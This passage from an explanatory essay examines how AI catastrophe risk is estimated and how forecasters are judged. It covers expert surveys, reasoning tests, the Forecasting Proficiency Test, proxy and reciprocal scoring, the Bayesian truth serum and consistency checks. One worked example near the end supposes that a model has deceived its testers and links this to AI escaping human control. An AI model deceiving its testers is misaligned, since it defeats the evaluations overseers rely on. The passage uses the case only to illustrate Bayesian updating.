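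Experts still have to supply many of a model's inputs, and their errors can multiply. Someone who overestimates the probability of each of five steps by 50% will overestimate the final probability by a factor of about 7.6 (1.5⁵). The participants thought the best judges would know both AI and the area at risk, but such people are rare. They doubted whether superforecasters could handle the more technical estimates.

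The participants also considered simulating experts with language models, which would be inexpensive. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the simulated experts would be judging the dangers of systems like themselves. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the AI Impacts risk question, and cautions that the answers probably echo published surveys of experts. If so, adding simulated experts to a panel would partly count the same human opinions twice.

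Jackson and colleagues concede that nobody can show that a model of catastrophic risk is accurate unless the catastrophes it is meant to help prevent actually occur. They suggest testing parts of a model instead, for example by comparing its estimate of how much AI helps novice hackers with the result of a controlled trial. They also note that two models can disagree about the total damage but agree about which precaution would reduce it most. A government choosing between precautions may need to know only which precaution works best.

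### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects these estimates as a basis for public policy, though not for research or private decisions. The two object that no comparable cases or theory support the estimates, and averaging does not remove a bias that all forecasters share. They also object on political grounds. A government that restricts the open release of AI models, for instance, burdens companies and researchers who could reasonably reject its beliefs about the future. It owes them an explanation, and an estimate based on intuition is not one.

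A government cannot treat a survey answer of 5% or 10% as a measurement, because the wording, the answer format and the choice of respondents can each change the result so much. Even people who offer a figure may acknowledge that it is not a reliable estimate. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade seemed not unreasonable, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

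Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk are probably too high. They say that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, that a high estimate can show commitment to the cause in the AI safety community, and that many forecasters belong to circles already worried about existential risk. But estimates could also be too low, because surveys may miss worried people at AI companies, and researchers who enjoy their work may prefer to think it harmless. The size and even the direction of the overall bias are therefore unknown. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that forecasters' track records do not reveal overestimates of rare risks, so they cannot use those records to show that the estimates are too high.

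In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, proposes asking for more than a probability. He gives the example of a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the "belief" in a star is 1/6. At most four could have one, so the "plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a star a probability of 1/3.

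For AI, an expert would divide 1 among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). The three measures are then

belief = C

plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

The last formula assumes, as with the die, that what the expert does not know resembles what she knows. It gives a probability of 25% both for an expert who answers C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0 and for one who answers C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. A survey that asked only for a probability would record them as agreeing, although the first claims to have complete evidence and the second almost none. Plausibility is 25% for the first and 99.7% for the second.

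Lohn hopes that clearer terms would also remove some of the disagreement about AI risk. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* describes a follow-up to the XPT that gives mixed evidence for this. The study had only 22 participants, but each spent 50 to 100 hours on the question. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Karger says that the two groups came to understand each other's arguments but hardly moved closer, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap. However, when the question covered 1,000 years and a wider range of disasters, the figures were 40% and 30%, which means that much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about timing.

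Lohn's questions would make ignorance visible, but the answers would still be judgments that nobody can score, and they might depend just as much on wording. They also leave a decision open. Suppose a $1 billion precaution would halve the chance of a catastrophe that a government values at $1 trillion. If the government weighs only expected costs, the precaution is worthwhile when

0.5 × p × $1 trillion > $1 billion, or p > 0.2%

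The expert who admits to knowing almost nothing has a belief of 0.1%, which is too low to justify government action, and a plausibility of 99.7%, which is far more than enough. The two measures give opposite answers, so the government still needs a rule for acting under ignorance.

Karger replies to critics of forecasting that officials already rely on forecasts without stating them. He is right in this example, because a government that rejects the precaution acts as if the risk were below 0.2%. But the need to decide does not make a survey of AI risk more accurate. Karger also argues that published estimates give a debate a starting point, as regular surveys of economists do for inflation. However, economists soon learn what inflation was and can find out whose forecasts to trust.

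A government can sometimes decide without an accurate figure. If one adviser puts the risk at 3% and another at 0.4%, both should support the $1 billion precaution. If it cost $10 billion, the threshold would be 2% and only the first adviser should support it. The government would then have to explain why it found one adviser's arguments better, the kind of justification Narayanan and Kapoor ask for.

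## Reasoning tests as predictors of forecasting accuracy

A government choosing between two advisers might assess their general reasoning with short psychological tests, which don't require a track record. Several teams have compared people's scores on these tests with the accuracy of their forecasts.

### What the tests ask

The best-known test of cognitive reflection has three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. A longer version of the test asks whether "roses are flowers" follows from "all flowers have petals" and "roses have petals". It does not, even though roses are flowers. Yagudin, Grilo and Leech note in *Good judgment* (2023) that about half of new participants have already seen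 the original test, and someone who remembers the answers does not need to reflect.

Numeracy tests involve simple calculations with probabilities. For example, suppose 500 of a town's 1,000 inhabitants sing in a choir. If 100 of the singers and 300 of the other inhabitants are men, the probability that a randomly chosen man sings in the choir is 100 / 400, or 25%.

In a matrix reasoning test, the participant sees a grid of shapes with one missing and has to work out the rule that links the others. If every complete row shows a triangle, a square and a pentagon, and the last row shows only a triangle and a square, the missing shape is a pentagon. Number series tests use the same idea with numbers. For example, the next number after 2, 5, 11 and 23 is 47.

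Actively open-minded thinking is a willingness to look for evidence against one's own beliefs and to take it seriously. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire in which people rate how much they agree with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness." Respondents can guess which answer sounds better, so the score partly reflects how they like to describe themselves.

A Bayesian updating task tests whether people revise a probability by the right amount. One bag contains 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another contains 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds that the bag is the mostly red one by 0.7 / 0.3, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, which gives

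(0.7 / 0.3)⁸⁻⁴ ≈ 30 to 1

or a probability of about 97%. People usually give a much lower figure.

Denominator neglect is the habit of judging a chance by the number of winning cases while ignoring the total. A participant might have to choose between a box with 1 winning ticket in 10 and a box with 9 in 100. The first box offers the better chance, but the second can seem better because it has more winning tickets.

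In a calibration quiz, people answer factual questions and state how confident they are in each answer. For example, one true-or-false test of political knowledge included the statement that Azerbaijan and Armenia had formally settled their border dispute. Someone who is 80% confident on average but gets 70% of the answers right is overconfident by ten percentage points. The quiz is similar to the seed questions in Cooke's method, but simpler.

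### Test scores and past accuracy in two tournaments

Researchers describe the link between test scores and accuracy with a correlation, r, which is 0 when there is no link and 1 when the link is perfect. If scores and accuracy jointly follow a bell curve, the chance that the higher scorer of two random people is also the better forecaster is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

with the angle in radians. A correlation of 0.2 gives a 56% chance, one of 0.5 gives 67%, and one of 0.8 gives 80%.

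*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 participants in the Good Judgment Project, who took a set of tests before they started forecasting. Over two years, they answered an average of 121 of the tournament's 199 questions. Participants could choose easy questions, so the study compared each person's Brier score on a question with everyone else's scores on it. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) used data from a later US intelligence tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. The first season had 326 volunteers, and the second had 547 people recruited through Amazon's marketplace for online work.

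*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) collects the results of these and other studies. In the table, a positive correlation means people with better scores made more accurate forecasts. A dash means the review gives no figure.

| Predictor | Good Judgment Project | Hybrid competition, volunteers | Hybrid competition, online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix reasoning | 0.23 | 0.15 | – |
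| Number series | – | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Cognitive reflection | 0.15 | 0.20 | – |
| Numeracy | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 0 and 0.15 | – |
| Political knowledge | 0.18 and 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Little overconfidence about political knowledge | – | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Past accuracy | 0.37 to 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

Reasoning tests predict forecasting skill, but only weakly. Matrix reasoning scores have a correlation of 0.23 with forecasting accuracy, so the person with the higher score is the better forecaster in about 57% of pairs. In the Good Judgment Project, combining the intelligence tests into one score did not raise the correlation, which was 0.22.

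The quiz about confidence was a surprisingly weak predictor, given that it comes closest to measuring calibration directly. Asking people about their thinking style also gave disappointing results. Tetlock had found a correlation of 0.35 between being a fox and being well calibrated among political experts, who answered a series of questions about how they think. When Mellers and colleagues simply asked people whether they were more of a fox or a hedgehog, the correlation with accuracy was 0.09. Academic standing was no better a predictor. Two studies in the review compared researchers' accuracy with their h-index, which measures how often other scientists cite their work, and found correlations of zero and 0.15.

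Past accuracy was clearly the best predictor. In a study that randomly split each forecaster's questions into two halves, accuracy on one half had a correlation of 0.75 with accuracy on the other, but both halves reflected the same effort and the same period. People's rankings from one year to the next, when circumstances could change, had a correlation of 0.37, which is still higher than the correlation for any single test in the same tournament.

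A track record does not have to be long before it is worth more than a test. Mellers and colleagues report an internal consistency of 0.88 for the Brier scores over the whole tournament, which implies that scores on any two questions have a correlation of about 0.035. For a record of n questions, the Spearman–Brown formula then gives

reliability = 0.035n / (1 + 0.035(n − 1))

and the record's correlation with overall accuracy is the square root of 0.88 times this reliability. That is about 0.25 for two questions and 0.49 for ten. By this rough calculation, two resolved questions say as much about a forecaster as the matrix test does. But each question was open for 109 days on average, while the matrix test takes minutes.

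Practice seemed to reduce the advantage of high scorers. The correlation between matrix reasoning scores and accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. Accuracy was more strongly correlated with how often people updated their forecasts (0.49) and with working in a team (0.30) than with their test scores. The correlation with updating does not prove that updating improves accuracy, but the evidence for a causal effect is stronger for teamwork because the project assigned people to teams at random.

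### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

Mark Himmelstein, Sophie Ma Zhu and colleagues, several of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, make a much stronger claim for a newer test that combines cognitive tasks with real forecasting questions. Their preprint *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, which first appeared in 2024, reports that one hour of testing explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy.

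The developers tried a set of tasks that produced 20 scores. The tasks included every kind of test described above except the open-mindedness questionnaire, along with tests of vocabulary, graph reading and the ability to apply a rule for choosing between products. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) describes another task, a questionnaire that measures how well people understand and apply the rules of probability. The full set takes about 103 minutes, so only part of it fits in a one-hour test.

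The forecasting questions ask for numbers. Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, give the example of how much US food prices would rise in the 12 months to May 2024. For each question the forecaster states five quantiles, and the scoring rule penalises each one separately. If q is the quantile's probability, the penalty is

q × (outcome − estimate) when the outcome is higher than the estimate

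(1 − q) × (estimate − outcome) when it is lower

For example, suppose forecasters give three quantiles for the rise in food prices, which turns out to be 4%. A forecaster who gave 1%, 2% and 3% as her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles scores 0.05 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.95 × 1 = 2.10, where lower is better. Another, who gave 0%, 2% and 5%, scores 0.05 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.25. If prices had risen by 2%, the first would have scored 0.10 and the second 0.25. Giving a narrower range therefore improves the score if the range contains the answer, but worsens it otherwise.

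Setti and colleagues divide each forecast error by the amount the quantity has typically varied in the past (its historical standard deviation), so that an error of cents in petrol prices can be compared with an error of thousands of dollars in house prices. They then estimate each person's ability with a statistical model in which better forecasters' answers scatter less around the answer expected for that question. If nearly everyone misses in the same direction, the model treats the miss as unforeseeable. The only person to predict a surprise correctly would therefore receive a lower ability estimate than someone who made the usual mistake. The penalties described above do not have this flaw.

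The main study surveyed 1,194 participants in seven weekly waves. Its 32 forecasting questions covered subjects such as finance, politics, technology and energy. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,147 respondents recruited online, with a mean age of 43. Setti and colleagues followed a preregistered plan to use answers from the second, fourth and sixth waves to predict accuracy in the first and last. The forecasts used for prediction were therefore separate from those being predicted, but all were of the same kind and made within a few weeks.

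### What 75% of the variance means

The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so 75% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87. Using the test to predict each person's accuracy would give errors half as large, on average, as assuming everyone had average accuracy, because the square root of the unexplained 25% is 0.5.

The test predicts forecasting accuracy this well partly because it includes forecasting questions. An earlier version explained somewhat more than 60% of the variance in accuracy, but its cognitive tasks alone explained only about 40%, a correlation of 0.63. The cognitive tasks can be scored immediately, but full results from the hour-long test take a month or more because the forecasting questions must first resolve.

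Some studies correct their correlations for measurement error, which can change the result a great deal. Forecasters' scores depend partly on luck, as *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* points out, and luck weakens the observed link with any test. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability of the accuracy scores:

corrected r = observed r / √reliability

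An observed correlation of 0.67 explains 45% of the variance in accuracy scores. If those scores had a reliability of 0.6, correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation to 0.67 / √0.6 ≈ 0.87, which explains 75%. The 45% describes the scores a tester would see, while the 75% estimates the link with underlying skill. The abstract of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* does not specify whether its own 75% is corrected in this way, so the test may predict observed scores less well than that figure suggests.

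The cognitive tasks still predicted accuracy far better than the tests used in the tournaments, where correlations were about 0.2. A score based on many tasks is more reliable than one based on a few short ones. The Good Judgment Project's numeracy test had only three questions, and 86% to 93% of participants answered each one correctly. The newer study also removed differences in effort over months, since everyone answered assigned questions in the same few weeks.

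Careless participants may also account for some of the correlation. A person who clicks through a survey without reading will fail the reasoning tasks and give wild forecasts. Suppose 10% of participants do this and score two standard deviations worse than the rest on both measures. The overall correlation would be about 0.26 even if there were no link among the other 90%. Carelessness on that scale could not produce a correlation of 0.67 by itself, but any part it did produce would not help in choosing between two serious researchers.

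As of October 2026, the test still appears to be a preprint, and there seems to be no published replication by an independent team.

### Why elite forecasters are hard to identify

The test is better at identifying poor forecasters than excellent ones, partly because most of the tasks are fairly easy. In a simple model, the information a question provides about a person is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is their chance of answering correctly. This value is 0.25 for someone with an even chance and about 0.01 for someone with a 99% chance, so an easy question provides about 25 times as much information about the first person as about the second.

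Harder reasoning tasks might predict forecasting accuracy better, but superforecasters do not always score much higher than other people on these either. Yagudin and colleagues describe a task in which people choose which probabilities they would need to know to judge whether evidence supports a hypothesis. Superforecasters chose a correct pair 41% of the time, ordinary forecasters 36% and undergraduates 32%.

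*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that the top 20% of participants forecast about as accurately as superforecasters, and that two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile. Suppose 20 people in a population of 1,000 have a superforecaster's skill. An organisation that hired everyone above the 75th percentile would hire about 13 of the 20, along with about 237 other people. Those others might do just as well on a few questions about prices and polls, but superforecasters would probably do better in a year-long tournament, which gives more scope to people who keep looking for news and revising their forecasts.

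### Adaptive testing

There is no point in giving strong forecasters a task that reveals little about them. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) developed a version of the cognitive tests in which each task depends on how well the person did on the earlier ones. Graduate admission tests such as the GRE use the same principle.

They first estimated how informative each of the 20 scores is about people at different levels of ability. In the pilot study, 170 participants recruited on Facebook each answered 15 forecasting questions. The 1,194 participants in the main study also provided the data for the Forecasting Proficiency Test, so the study's results are not independent confirmation. Average test scores had a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy in the pilot, and a model-based score had a correlation of about 0.67 in the main study.

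Much shorter sets of tasks did nearly as well. These are the pilot's results:

| Tasks | Time | Correlation with accuracy | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A selected set, including cognitive reflection, denominator neglect and numeracy | 17 minutes | 0.61 | 37% |
| The same set plus matrix reasoning and another abstract reasoning test | 38 minutes | 0.67 | 45% |
| All tasks | 103 minutes | 0.70 | 49% |

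Merkle and colleagues then simulated giving the pilot participants the tasks adaptively. The procedure began with denominator neglect, which takes two or three minutes and already correlated above 0.5 with accuracy. After about an hour, further tasks added almost nothing to the prediction. But the procedure chose nearly the same order for everyone, so most of the time saved came from dropping uninformative tasks, and a fixed list would work almost as well.

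The calibration quiz was among the tasks that revealed least about the single general ability that Merkle and colleagues assumed lies behind all the tasks. They acknowledge that a task that does badly by this standard could still measure a separate part of forecasting skill, and calibration might be such a part. An organisation that used the shortened test to choose advisers on AI risk would mainly select for quick and careful reasoning with numbers, and would learn little about whether the advisers know how far to trust their own beliefs.

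### When everyone scores well

A test that distinguishes between members of the public may not distinguish between researchers, because researchers have already been selected over years for the same abilities. This effect, called range restriction, is easy to calculate for a correlation of 0.63 between scores on the cognitive tasks and forecasting accuracy.

Let accuracy have a standard deviation of 1 in the public. The part that the tasks predict then has a standard deviation of 0.63, and the rest, which comes from luck and everything the tasks do not measure, has one of √(1 − 0.63²) ≈ 0.78. Now take a group whose test scores are only half as spread out. The predictable part shrinks to 0.315, but the rest stays at 0.78, so the correlation becomes

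0.315 / √(0.315² + 0.78²) ≈ 0.38

The table applies the same calculation to the whole test, assuming the claimed 75% is accurate. The last two columns give the chance that, of two people, the one with the higher score is the better forecaster.

| | Variance explained, public | Variance explained, half the spread | Better forecaster identified, public | Better forecaster identified, half the spread |
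|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tasks | 40% | 14% | 72% | 62% |
| Whole test | 75% | 43% | 83% | 73% |

The halved spread in ability is an assumption, not a measurement of AI safety researchers, but there are signs that ability varies less in groups like theirs. Almost two-thirds of the forecasters studied by Mellers and colleagues had some postgraduate education, and the group averaged 2.10 on the three-question cognitive reflection test, close to the 2.18 recorded for MIT students. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, number series and numeracy tests predicted accuracy about twice as well among the online workers as among the volunteers, which a wider range of ability among the workers would explain.

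Range restriction probably does not fully explain the low tournament correlations. It could reduce a correlation of 0.67 to 0.22 only if the forecasters' scores were about a quarter as spread out as the public's. The better tests and more uniform conditions in the newer study probably account for much of the difference.

A test can still be useful within a group where its correlation with accuracy is low. In the calculation above, a researcher who scores a given number of points higher than a colleague has the same expected advantage in accuracy as before, but large differences in scores are rarer. In practice, the advantage may shrink at the top, because the tasks may be too easy to reveal differences between people with nearly perfect scores.

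### The kinds of question used to validate the tests

The Good Judgment Project asked, for example, whether North Korea would test a nuclear device within three months. The Forecasting Proficiency Test asked about quantities with a recorded history, in subjects that ordinary people can understand, and the answers arrived within months. A forecaster can extend the recent trend in food prices and allow for the usual variation. Number series and denominator neglect tasks require similar skills, so it makes sense that they predict accuracy on such questions.

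On questions with little evidence, forecasters have no past record to extrapolate from, as they do with food prices. A strong correlation between reasoning test scores and accuracy on food prices is therefore not yet evidence that the test predicts good judgment about AI risk, though careful reasoning presumably helps there too.

In the Bayesian updating task, participants know exactly how many red chips each bag contains, so they can calculate the strength of the evidence instead of having to judge it. Suppose two researchers both put the chance that advanced AI will escape human control at 5%, and then learn that a model has deceived its testers. One thinks this result is four times as likely if control will eventually fail as if it will not, and correctly raises her estimate to about 17%. The other thinks it is equally likely either way and correctly stays at 5%. Both would get full marks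 on the chip task, because they disagree only about how strong the evidence is, and the task doesn't test that judgment.

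## Scoring judgment when no answer is available

A tester can score the chip task because it has a right answer. On a question without one, the tester has to compare a judgment with something else, such as other people's forecasts, the same person's other judgments, or ratings of the arguments behind it.

### Comparing forecasts with a crowd

Intersubjective scoring measures a forecaster against other people's forecasts instead of against outcomes. The simplest version, proxy scoring, treats a crowd's average forecast as if it were the true probability. It is appealing because scores are ready as soon as everyone has answered. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 different questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, and the outcomes may take months to arrive.

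Let f be a person's forecast and c the crowd's. Her proxy score is the Brier score she would get on average if the crowd were right:

c(1 − f)² + (1 − c)f² = (f − c)² + c(1 − c)

If the crowd gives an event a 25% chance and an expert gives it 15%, her proxy score is 0.10² + 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.20. The second term is the same for everyone who answers the question, so people's rank on proxy scores depends only on how far their forecasts are from the crowd's.

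A forecaster's distance from the crowd can still be a good guide to her accuracy if the crowd's errors average out to zero over many questions and are unrelated to her own. The crowd's errors then add the same amount to every forecaster's expected penalty and leave the ranking unchanged. But if the crowd is 10 points too low on every question, the best score goes to a forecaster who is also 10 points too low. According to *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019), the crowd's forecasts must give an unbiased estimate of the true probability for these proxy scores to reflect accuracy.

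Witkowski and colleagues, who developed proper proxy scoring rules, recommend first moving the crowd's average away from 50%, because an average tends to be too cautious when each forecaster has only part of the evidence. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 70% into 84%. It would also turn a 3% forecast of AI catastrophe into 0.1%, and nobody could check whether that made the forecast better or worse.

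People who know how the scoring works may also stop reporting what they believe. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains that the method rewards honesty if forecasters consider the crowd's estimate better than their own, but that there is no theoretical guarantee of honesty. A forecaster who thinks the crowd is wrong will score best by reporting what they expect the crowd to say.

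Proxy scores work fairly well on short-range questions. In *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho analysed 175 people who forecast the same events in five rounds, including the price of Bitcoin, COVID-19 cases and the 2020 US presidential election. Average proxy scores and average Brier scores had a correlation of 0.66, so in roughly 73% of pairs, the person with the better proxy score also had the better Brier score. Himmelstein and colleagues also split 11 of the events into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways. Proxy scores on one group predicted accuracy on the other almost as well as Brier scores did.

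Proxy scores were mainly useful for screening out people who make large errors. They distinguished less well between good forecasters, and the reasoning tests have the same weakness.

An example from the XPT shows what happens when the whole crowd makes the same mistake. Suppose a tester had used the superforecasters' 2.3% for Olympiad gold, which AI went on to achieve, as the proxy to score two other people:

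| Forecast | Proxy score beforehand | Brier score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The proxy score ranks them in the wrong order, which only becomes clear once the outcome is known. For extinction by 2100, no outcome will arrive in time to correct the ranking, and the ranking depends on which crowd the tester picks. An answer of 3% looks perfect when measured against the AI experts' median, but like a large overestimate against the superforecasters' median of 0.38%.

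### Predicting another team's forecasts

In proxy scoring, people forecast an event and the tester compares their forecasts with the crowd's, whereas in reciprocal scoring they know from the start that they must predict what others will forecast. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into separate teams and rewarding each person for coming close to the other team's median. The XPT later used this method for questions that will not resolve for decades.

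Their argument that this encourages honesty rests on a simple model. A forecaster cares to some degree about being right (α) and to some degree about the prize (π). If she believes the answer is T and expects the others to say M, her best report is

f = (αT + πM) / (α + π)

In the model, each forecaster receives an unbiased piece of evidence about the truth. She has no reason to think the others' evidence points elsewhere, so T and M are equal and she reports what she believes. But if she puts a risk at 10%, expects the others to say 1%, and cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth, she will report 1.9%.

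Karger and colleagues argue that forecasters with proven records have little reason to expect bias from each other. That is reasonable for elections and oil prices, but nobody has a proven record on AI catastrophe, and experts and superforecasters already know that they disagree about it.

Forecasters could also agree on an answer that took little effort. Suppose three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing only her own answer. Karger and colleagues propose including at least one person who always works hard and making sure the others know it.

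Someone who has found evidence that the other team lacks has a reason to ignore it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This calculation fits an obscure news article better than an original argument, which may occur to nobody else. A forecaster who has thought of a new reason to worry about AI, or a new reason not to, would score better by leaving it out, which is a serious drawback on questions that people judge mainly by argument.

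Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to prizes for accuracy, for coming close to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, or by lottery. They measured errors relative to the lottery group, and lower numbers are better. The median was −0.53 for people rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the panel, and −0.34 for the lottery group.

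Rewarding people for matching the panel therefore worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy. But the superforecasters on the panel were very good at these questions, with a median of −0.87, so the best guess at their forecast was almost the same as the best guess at the outcome. The experiment could not show what happens when the panel is wrong.

Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than rewarding accuracy (−0.51 against −0.61) on a second measure, which used five quantiles from each person. This measure is a poor test of calibration because it added up the squared distance of every quantile from the outcome, which favoured people who gave nearly the same number five times.

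A second study, by Karger and colleagues, used questions that can never resolve. Two teams of a dozen top forecasters predicted each other's estimates of US deaths from COVID-19 under 11 policies and two combinations of policies. The researchers asked them to imagine that a policy began immediately and that nothing else changed at first. Without this instruction, someone who thinks masks save lives might still expect more deaths under a mask order, because governments tend to issue such orders when deaths are rising. The teams' estimates converged, and the researchers judge that the resulting recommendations held up well in hindsight.

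AI safety researchers could use the same design to compare strategies. However, two teams of similar people can choose the same strategy because they share an assumption, so their agreement is weak evidence that the strategy is the best one.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls these measures a "silver standard" and advises treating them warily, trusting them only where they reduce noise or bias, or predict things that someone can check. It suggests asking every long-range question twice, once about the event and once about the other team's forecasts, so that people get feedback within days. Fast feedback is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skill, but this feedback is about colleagues' opinions, and someone could become excellent at predicting those without learning anything about AI.

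### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec proposed another method in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum, which can reward a minority for disagreeing with the crowd. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. An answer then earns

ln(share who gave it / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Someone who holds a view should therefore expect it to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, which gives her a reason to state it honestly.

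Suppose a survey asks whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, and 60% of respondents wrongly say yes and expect 90% of people to agree with them. The other 40% know that the capital is Canberra and that many people get this wrong, so they expect 75% to say yes. The geometric mean of the predicted shares is about 14% for "no" and 84% for "yes", so "no" scores ln(0.40 / 0.14) ≈ 1.0 and "yes" scores ln(0.60 / 0.84) ≈ −0.3. The correct answer scores higher because the people who give it anticipate the common mistake, while those who make the mistake expect little disagreement.

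Worried people and sceptics both know that the other side exists, so knowledge of AI risk is not distributed like this. Publicity can also distort the result. If respondents predict on average that 30% of researchers expect a catastrophe, but only 20% do, everyone who expects one is marked down by 0.4, whether or not they are right.

In their paper on reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frank and others in which Prelec's method made answers to online surveys more honest. An honest answer may still be wrong. If everyone in a group sincerely holds the same false belief and expects the others to hold it too, there is no dissenting minority for the method to reward.

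### Consistency

A tester can avoid relying on a crowd by checking whether a person's answers fit together. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that advanced AI will exist by 2040, and a 20% chance of a catastrophe if it does. The chance that both happen is then

0.5 × 0.2 = 10%

Her probability of a catastrophe from any cause must be at least that high, because it includes catastrophes in worlds with advanced AI. If she gives it only 5%, at least one of her three numbers is wrong.

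If she bets on her numbers, she is certain to lose money. By her own estimates, $10 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if advanced AI arrives by 2040 and a catastrophe follows, and $5 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 after any catastrophe. If she buys the first ticket and sells the second, she is $5 down. She can't recover the $5, because whenever she collects $100 on the first ticket, she owes $100 on the second.

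Making her forecasts consistent can also make them more accurate, whatever happens. The table shows the total squared error for two forecasts, one that both events will happen and one that a catastrophe of some kind will happen. It compares her original figures of 10% and 5% with 7.5% for each.

| What happens | 10% and 5% | 7.5% and 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.0125 | 0.0113 |
| Catastrophe, but no advanced AI by 2040 | 0.9125 | 0.8613 |
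| Advanced AI by 2040 and a catastrophe | 1.7125 | 1.7113 |

The new figures have a lower total squared error in every row. For any inconsistent set of probabilities, some consistent set has a lower total in every possible case, which is why consistency is necessary for good judgment. But other ways of making her probabilities consistent can increase her error. If she raised her 5% to 10% and there was no catastrophe, her total would be 0.02 instead of 0.0125. She could also resolve the contradiction by halving her estimate of either AI's arrival or its danger.

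Consistency is far from enough to show good judgment. Her first two answers are consistent with any overall probability of catastrophe from 10% to 60%, depending on how dangerous she thinks the world would be without advanced AI. Someone who answers 99% to all three questions is consistent, and so is someone who gives 1% to advanced AI, 1% to catastrophe if it arrives and 0.1% to catastrophe overall.

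The easiest way to be consistent is to be certain of one story and answer 0% or 100% to every question. Tetlock's foxes were better calibrated than his hedgehogs but less consistent. Still, Himmelstein and colleagues list consistency among the traits that predict accuracy, so inconsistent answers are a reason to doubt a forecaster, particularly on the questions where those answers conflict.

Testing people this way is awkward because they remember their earlier answers and can adjust the later ones. Researchers avoid this with AI models by putting each question to a fresh copy. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) includes ACCoRD, a benchmark that checks AI models for contradictions on conceptual questions. One copy might give the probability of A, and another the probability that A and B are both true, which should not be higher than the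 probability of A. A language model generated nearly 14,000 such tests of 18 types, and the researchers checked and approved 567.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Two people who disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe may still agree that a particular objection is weak. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea. The dataset, later named LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), pairs texts that defend a position with critiques of them, and human raters judge how good each critique is. The topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics.

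One position is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains a moral claim. This is wrong because the premise only describes what someone believes, and three raters gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Another critique is that the moral claim is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 wrongly gave the first critique 0.9.

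Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

| Scale | What raters judge |
|---|---|
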